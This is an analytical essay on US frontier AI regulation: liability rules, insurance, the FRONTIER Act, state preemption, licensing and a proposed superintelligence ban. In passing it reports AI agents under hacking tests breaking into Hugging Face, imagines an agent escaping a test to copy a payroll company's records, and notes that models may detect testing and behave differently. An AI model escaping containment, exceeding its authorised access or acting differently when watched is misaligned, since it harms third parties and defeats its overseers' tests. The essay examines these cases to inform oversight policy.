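Expected payment: 0.01 x $1 trillion = $10 billion

If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion in damage, paying for the first $1 trillion bankrupts it, and its shareholders lose nothing more. They therefore bear only a tenth of the damage.

Suppose that $20 billion of extra safety work would halve the chance of disaster and so prevent $50 billion in expected harm. Omitting the work would be negligent under Hand's formula, because it costs less than the harm it would prevent. But under strict liability, the work would reduce the company's expected payment by only $5 billion. Under negligence, it could save the company its entire expected payment of $10 billion, because a careful company owes nothing, but that is still only half the cost of the work. A developer that cared only about its shareholders' money would skip the work under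 either rule.

Executives also care about their reputations and their own lives, and many developers say they take catastrophic risk seriously. The threat of liability can add only so much to those motives, because bankruptcy caps how much a company can lose. After the worst disasters, there may be no working court in which to sue.

### Punitive damages, insurance and the nuclear precedent

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should use smaller accidents to make AI developers pay for the catastrophes they risked. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to cover the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation after a catastrophe. Weil would drop the usual requirement that the company acted maliciously or recklessly,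 and he also favours strict liability.

In the example above, the expected harm that victims could not collect is $90 billion. If the model has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident first, a court would have to award $90 billion / 0.5 = $180 billion after that accident to make the company's expected payment equal to the expected harm. If the chance of a smaller accident is only 10%, the award rises to $900 billion, nearly the company's whole value. The method works best for catastrophes that smaller accidents usually precede, and it does not work if no smaller accident happens first.

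Constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be valid. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, an award of nine times that would be $450 million, whereas the $180 billion award would be 3,600 times the damage. Supporters can point to *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But the plan would probably need a sympathetic Supreme Court.

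Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that had never happened, and experts disagree widely about that probability. Weil's supporters can fairly answer that awarding only ordinary damages amounts to setting it at zero. More practically, a company facing such an award would have a strong incentive to hide small accidents, so the plan would also need strict reporting duties.

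Compulsory insurance is another answer, which Weil also supports. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Another $1 trillion of cover in the example would raise the expected payment to $20 billion, still only a fifth of the expected harm. No such policy exists, since the capital of the whole global reinsurance industry is below $1 trillion. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has had few. Insurance looks more useful for accidents that cause millions or low billions of dollars in harm, where it could pay victims and reward good practice.

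Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power in 1957. Insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and companies would not build reactors without protection against larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy the available insurance, promised $500 million more from the government, and capped liability at the total. An industry pool later replaced most of the government's share. Each reactor now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

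A liability pool gives companies a reason to watch one another. A developer that had to contribute after a competitor's disaster would care how that competitor tested its agents. But about 90 reactors share the nuclear pool, while the United States has only a few frontier developers. These developers might also use joint safety work to limit competition.

The most serious objection is to the cap, which Congress designed to get an industry started. Once damages exceed the cap, victims depend on Congress to vote them more money. In the example above, a $16 billion cap would cut the company's expected payment from $10 billion to $160 million. A similar law for AI could therefore make developers less careful unless it set the cap very high or came with strong safety rules.

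### New bills and old laws

Two bills from autumn 2026 would make it easier to hold AI companies responsible. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the federal computer hacking law. The bill would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop the conduct, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

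MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley describing his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill stops short of the strict liability this suggests, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. In a case like Hugging Face, the developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. The dispute would be over its safeguards, and an ignored alert would hurt its case. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help victims of a biological attack.

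On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Suing is a particular problem for third parties because they never chose to use the model and have no contract with its developer.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He called the break-in one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab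 had identified.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000. But Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices, and wants a judge to order changes to those practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Such an order could cover the company's internal testing, which officials cannot stop under California's disclosure law. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. A California appeals court upheld its use against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected its use against an opioid maker in 2021.

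The Federal Trade Commission is relying on existing law as well. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony without first proving that anyone broke the law, so it could obtain the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot read. It can also act against an unfair practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, even if none has happened yet.

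FTC cases often end in an order that requires regular outside assessments. The agency's 2012 order against Facebook included this requirement, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments. In 2017, PwC told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that period, Facebook had learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on millions of its users.

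## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over state law

Congress could preempt the Illinois law that requires audits starting in 2028, so those audits may never take place. Since 2025, Republican leaders have tried several times to limit state AI laws, at first without offering federal safety rules in exchange. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 includes such rules, and its Democratic co-author is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

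### From a moratorium to a bargain

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had led the push for the moratorium, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). That November, President Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill (*Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, Common Dreams, 2025). That attempt also failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

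Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose some federal broadband money, mainly what was left over after building networks. Since an executive order cannot override state law, the administration had to rely on lawsuits and financial pressure.

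The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker, notice-based law on May 14, 2026, before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have contributed to the change, but they produced no precedent the department could use against other states. Colorado's act was also a very different kind of law from California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

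In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement with another theory, that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The theory is also hard to apply to frontier safety, because Congress has not created a regulatory scheme for state disclosure laws to conflict with.

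In a legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House had meanwhile asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for preemption of state laws that imposed "undue burdens". States would keep their general consumer and child protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI, as Lennett notes, and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards, so preemption would have removed frontier developers' state regulators without creating a federal one.

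On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit and disclosure duties would have expired along with the restriction on states unless Congress renewed them. The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year.

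Two software industry groups backed the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised its preemption of state law. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators, including 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written".

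### Who H.R. 9925 covers

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and split it into separate bills. The one on frontier safety became H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, according to Congress's record as reproduced in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

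| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register; report on risks from internal use |
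| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The top tier contains about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill. The June draft's revenue test would have exempted a rich laboratory that sold nothing. H.R. 9925 requires such a laboratory to report incidents, but a laboratory that spent $20 billion on training could still avoid the framework and the audit if its revenue stayed below $50 million.

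A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company reach a dangerous capability with 3 x 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that company.

### Frameworks and two kinds of audit

SB 53 lets each company decide how much to promise in its safety framework. H.R. 9925 would give the under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements, so a company could no longer comply by publishing a vague plan. The requirements could still be weak, since the under secretary is a political appointee.

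Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer follows its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. For the biggest developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" must also judge whether the framework and the developer's other safety measures are good enough. It examines internal use as well as public releases, and it reports at least every six months. The government and the developer receive each report at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.

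This second audit goes further than anything in the Illinois law, but its standard is permissive. Safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose the model in the liability example, which had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, would also bring $200 billion in benefits. The benefits exceed the expected harm of $100 billion, so the model passes, even if the developer skips the $20 billion of extra safety work that a court applying Learned Hand's negligence formula would expect. The test also gives a company a reason to make optimistic forecasts of its model's benefits, and an evaluator would find those forecasts hard to disprove before release.

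If the evaluator finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The evaluator then gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The bill sets fines for failing to respond but doesn't expressly penalise an inadequate response. The government could sue if the developer had also broken the minimum requirements, or issue an emergency order if catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, the developer could apparently carry on despite a bad assessment.

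The developer still chooses and pays its evaluator, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. The bill's main safeguard is that the under secretary licenses evaluators and must revoke the licence of any that fails to identify inadequate safety measures. Evaluators would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity may be necessary to persuade a small firm to assess a trillion-dollar company's riskiest work, but under this bill a careless evaluator would risk little more than losing its licence.

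Supporters value the flexibility of this system. King, a research fellow at the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed evaluators to detailed technical standards in a statute, because methods change. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no independent market for such assessments exists yet. It wants the government to do the assessments at first and gradually hand them over to private firms. The bill's delays support this view, since the biggest developers do not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the first suitable licence is issued.

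### Incident reports

H.R. 9925 is much stricter about incidents than the state laws, because it counts a loss of control over a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

In the imagined case of March 1, 2027, in which an agent escaped a test and copied a payroll company's records, the developer might not have had to report to either state. If H.R. 9925's reporting duty were in force, the developer would have to tell the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control, which in this case means by 9 a.m. on March 4. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so the developer's lawyers might still argue that an agent told to hack was doing as instructed.

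Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. A report 30 days late could bring $30 million in fines, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the incident reports and could sue over violations. Members of the public could also report incidents, so the payroll company would not have to wait for the developer to do so.

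### Stopping a model in an emergency

H.R. 9925 would give the commerce secretary a power that neither California nor New York has. The secretary could restrict or halt a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. If the secretary served an order on March 1, the process would run as follows:

1. Before March 1, the secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary can skip this chance if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing.
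2. On March 1, a provisional order takes effect. Unless it provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.
3. By March 11, the developer can ask for a hearing. The secretary, who must show adequate evidence for the order, decides the case within 30 days of the request.
4. By April 15, the provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it on a new finding.
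5. Once there is a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A developer might thus have to stop work for 45 days before a court could examine the evidence, although the developer could bring a constitutional challenge earlier. Under Anthropic's draft bill, which the company shared privately with members of Congress, the Commerce Department would instead have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval better protects a company against a mistaken or vindictive secretary. But the attack on Hugging Face peaked over three days, so a court would have to act very quickly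 to stop a similar one.

The word "imminent" may also restrain the secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which could cover a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. On that reading, the secretary could stop almost any model that posed a catastrophic risk. A narrower reading would require the disaster itself to be close, and the courts would have to choose between the two.

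The bill makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other powers for other reasons, such as export controls to keep a model from foreign users.

### What section 9(b) takes from the states

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the section is aimed at.

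The clause is narrower than the June draft, which covered any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. They could also enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's nuisance and unfair-competition suit against OpenAI could probably continue. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, supported the bill after this change, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

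Section 9(b) is also permanent, whereas the June restriction would have expired after three years. It protects developers of every size, even though the bill's own duties apply only to those that cross 10^26 operations. A state could not require a safety plan from the maker of a small model designed to work with viruses, and the federal government would not require one either. Governor Newsom worried about such small, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

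The timing also leaves a gap, because Section 9(b) would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If Trump had signed the bill on December 1, 2026, California could have lost the power to enforce SB 53's safety plans that day, with no federal plan due until December 1, 2027. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises the worse possibility that courts could strike down the federal duties and leave the preemption standing.

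The word "new" is also unclear. It could refer to obligations that a state adds after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. The sponsors evidently meant obligations beyond the federal ones, but a court would start with the statute's wording.

### Trahan's revision of November 19

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace section 9(b) with a federal floor, which would preempt weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

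Suppose a state requires an audit every year, while Congress requires one every two years. With a federal ceiling, the state's rule has no effect, and a developer audited in 2028 is not audited again until 2030. A dangerous lapse in early 2029 could go unnoticed for a year. With a federal floor, the developer has to satisfy both rules, so it would be audited every year, which means six audits from 2028 to 2033 instead of three. If each audit cost $5 million, the three extra audits would cost $15 million.

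H.R. 9925 already requires yearly compliance audits, so a federal floor, which states could exceed, would matter more for other improvements. For example, New York might want to pay auditors from a central fund and stop developers from choosing their own. Section 9(b) would block such a law, but a floor probably would not.

A floor is harder to apply when two laws differ in more than one way. New York can fine a large developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while H.R. 9925 allows up to $1 million a day. New York's maximum penalty is therefore higher for a report one day late but lower for one a month late. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws one provision at a time or as a whole. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by listing the state provisions that survive.

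*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises other changes reported by Politico. The new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company lets AI do most of the work of building its next models (recursive self-improvement). Wider incident reporting would be most useful if it covered warning signs like the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May. The duties on self-improvement would apply to work inside a company, where a model can affect its successors before the public has seen either.

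Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A federal minimum that states can exceed makes the bill easier for Democrats to support, but it removes much of what Republicans wanted in exchange.

Another bipartisan group, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah), and Don Beyer (D-Virginia), released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. The proposal is at an earlier stage than H.R. 9925, which has a full text, but it already has a Republican backer, which Trahan's revision may lack. Beyer also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members.

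### One rulebook or fifty

Frontier developers sell the same models across the country, so when one state requires a change to how a company trains its models, the change also affects customers in other states, who have no vote there. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The federal government also has classified intelligence and specialist testers that states lack. New York's AI office is only beginning to hire staff.

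Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue. He reasoned that without these laws, businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

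The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as Wagener assumed, and tax revenue fell in proportion, the $561 billion would become about $280 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of preempting the three laws that section 9(b) targets. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and only a few concerned catastrophic risks from frontier models. Whether a developer has 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident is unlikely to affect a hospital's decision to buy an AI scheduling tool.

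Those three laws aren't yet much of a patchwork either. They share most of their definitions and duties, and a developer can meet their different reporting deadlines by always using the shortest. The industry has more reason to worry about future laws, because it has been losing fights over state legislation. In 2026, for example, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto.

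The states can reply that they have passed binding rules for frontier developers while Congress has passed none. The state legislators warned in their letter that a freeze would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A ceiling would also make federal mistakes harder to correct, since only Congress could do so.

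H.R. 9925 lets state attorneys general sue, but a federal suit over the same violations would pause theirs. A lenient federal settlement might then end the state's case too. States would have little recourse against an administration that did not want to enforce the law.

On balance, the industry has a good case for overriding state reporting rules, because fifty forms would not protect anyone better than one. Its case for overriding state safety requirements is weak, because nobody yet knows what an adequate audit of a frontier developer looks like, and it seems premature to stop states from trying stronger audits.

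### After the November election

Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 Senate majority. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats will choose the committee chairs, issue the subpoenas and decide which bills reach a vote. H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

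The election makes a federal ceiling much less likely. Representative Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, would reject one. He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He does not oppose preemption in principle, and has asked the industry whether it would prefer rules from the federal government or from 50 states.

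Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks enough Republicans might support narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, as Scalise tried to do for the opposite purpose in 2025.

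The White House wants to limit state laws and Democrats want federal duties, so a compromise is possible. But a federal law that let states set stricter rules would give Trump few of the limits he wants, and one that barred stricter rules would drive away the allies Trahan is trying to win. If each side blocks the other's bill, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force. More states may pass such laws, because the Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments.

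## Proposals to license or ban the most advanced models

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer can release a frontier model without an official's approval. H.R. 9925 would keep that default, although an emergency order under the bill could stop a model later. Licensing reverses the default by making an activity illegal until an agency permits it, so a developer that gets no answer cannot legally proceed.

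Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a manufacturer applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted its safety but had no proof that it was unsafe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the law in 1962, and companies have since needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

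Licensing would move the burden of proof from the government to the developer. California has to prove that a developer broke its own safety framework, whereas an applicant for a licence would have to prove that it meets the standard. Understaffing at a licensing office would also hurt developers by keeping new models off the market, whereas if New York's new AI office can't keep up, reports go unread and models stay on sale.

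### From licences to compulsory tests

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale and be able to take the licence away. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, published a similar one-page framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. Developers would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit them.

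The government could therefore have refused a developer a licence. It is less clear whether the government could have refused a particular model, because the conditions concerned the developer's procedures and the framework set no maximum level of risk for models.

The senators' next proposal, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), was much weaker on this point. Within 90 days, the Energy Department would set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Testers would try to get around each model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, then give the developer a report. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting those duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

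The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, and the government can block a release only when the developer does not cooperate. If testers got a model to give usable instructions for making a pathogen in 40% of their attempts, the developer could still release it the day after receiving the report. But a developer that refused to hand over the weights of a harmless model and sold it anyway for 90 days would owe at least $90 million.

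The bill could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system that includes licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concludes that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority over developers, but that the duty to supply information and the fines create a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would become an active one. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. The department would need money to protect its copies of the country's most valuable models, since each copy gives thieves another target.

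Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another Republican, included an Energy Department testing programme of the same name in a broader technology bill, according to a summary from her office.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called for mandatory testing, which went beyond the voluntary review that Trump ordered the same month. But mandatory testing alone would be less than Altman had requested in 2023, because the company would still decide whether to release a model. The government could refuse a release only if Congress gave it that power and a standard for using it.

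### The argument for acting before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, made the fullest early argument for stronger government powers. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their argument starts from three premises.

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer can forecast fairly well how much more accurately a larger model will predict text, but not which new skills will come with that accuracy. Users may discover further skills after release by giving the model better instructions or tools.
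2. It is hard to keep a deployed model from causing harm. Developers do not know how to specify and enforce good behaviour in every situation, and users find ways around safeguards.
3. Capabilities spread. People can copy or steal a model's weights, and competitors can train a similar model.

If all three are true, officials who wait for harm may be unable to withdraw a dangerous model because too many people already have it. The paper therefore proposes safety standards for developers, registration and reporting requirements so that officials know about upcoming models, and a way to enforce compliance. Licensing is the strongest enforcement option it considers. The suggested standards include a risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring after release.

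The premises have held up well. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in July 2026 but did not foresee that hundreds of agents would attack another company. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

The inference from these premises to licensing is weaker than the premises themselves. If users discover a model's dangerous skills after release, an examiner may miss them beforehand. If capabilities spread to other developers within a year, denying one company a license delays the danger by a year at most. The case for licensing also needs a fourth premise, that an agency can tell an acceptable model from a dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues recognise some of these problems and warn that a licensing system could be too broad or fall under the influence of the companies it regulates.

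### What an applicant would have to prove

A drug company has to show, with evidence from well-controlled trials, that its drug works for a stated use and that the benefits outweigh the risks. The trials divide patients at random between the drug and a comparison treatment, so the difference in their health is a fair estimate of the drug's effect. The method also shows how much remains unknown. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases would be

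0.999^3,000 = about 0.05, or 5%.

A tester could do the same calculation for a model. If 3,000 ordinary requests produced no dangerous answers, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and a model that answers 10 million requests a day would then give 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The tester could run more requests, but a larger problem is that ordinary requests do not resemble an attacker's. A drug trial assumes that its patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, whereas an attacker searches for requests that make the model fail. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do.

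Nuclear regulators rely more on engineering analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that a plant will adequately protect the public, and one of its benchmarks is less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. That rate is too low to check by running a single reactor, so engineers estimate it from the failure rates of the plant's parts. If a cooling pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail together once in a million times. Events such as floods can disable both pumps at once, which makes the real rate higher, and engineers try to include them.

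Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a frontier model. Its safeguards are also not independent. If a developer trains a second model on similar text to check the first one's answers, one cleverly worded request may get past both. Multiplying their failure rates would make the system look far safer than it is.

A developer can make a good case that a weak model is safe by showing that experts with the best available tools cannot get it to complete any difficult step of building a weapon. Its safeguards then hardly matter. Once a model can complete such a step, the developer must show that the safeguards will hold, even against people who have not yet tried to get around them. So far, no developer can prove this to the standard that drug or nuclear regulators apply.

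A strict licence would therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models, at least for now, while under a lenient one regulators would mostly check whether the developer had followed sensible procedures. Opponents conclude that licensing is premature. Supporters can reply that nobody would let a company open a nuclear reactor on the grounds that the science was too immature to judge its safety.

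### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and presented the text on September 23. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, they cited promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their models became too dangerous to operate safely.

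The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system:

- Nobody may build or deploy artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the two definitions, either of which is enough: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
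- Work on advanced systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations, stops at once. It can resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
- Companies that build or sell advanced systems then need a federal charter. They must submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

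Senator Sanders' bill to ban superintelligent AI would give regulators full access to a company's systems, staff and facilities. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that an individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could have to hand over its technology to be destroyed. Companies would also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

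The pause could last years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later and issued its central mortgage rule in January 2013. A similar pace would stop advanced development for about two and a half years. "Fully staffed" is also an odd condition, since government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president who disliked the law could leave the department's top posts empty, but this would prolong the pause. Ending it would require staffing the department and issuing rules, though nothing in the sponsors' description guarantees that the rules would be strict.

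### Existing models under the bill

The pause would cover far more than the newest models. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took almost four times the threshold of 10^25 operations. At the chip speed in the earlier example, about 3,000 chips could reach the threshold in 96 days, a tenth of the chips needed to reach 10^26 in the same time.

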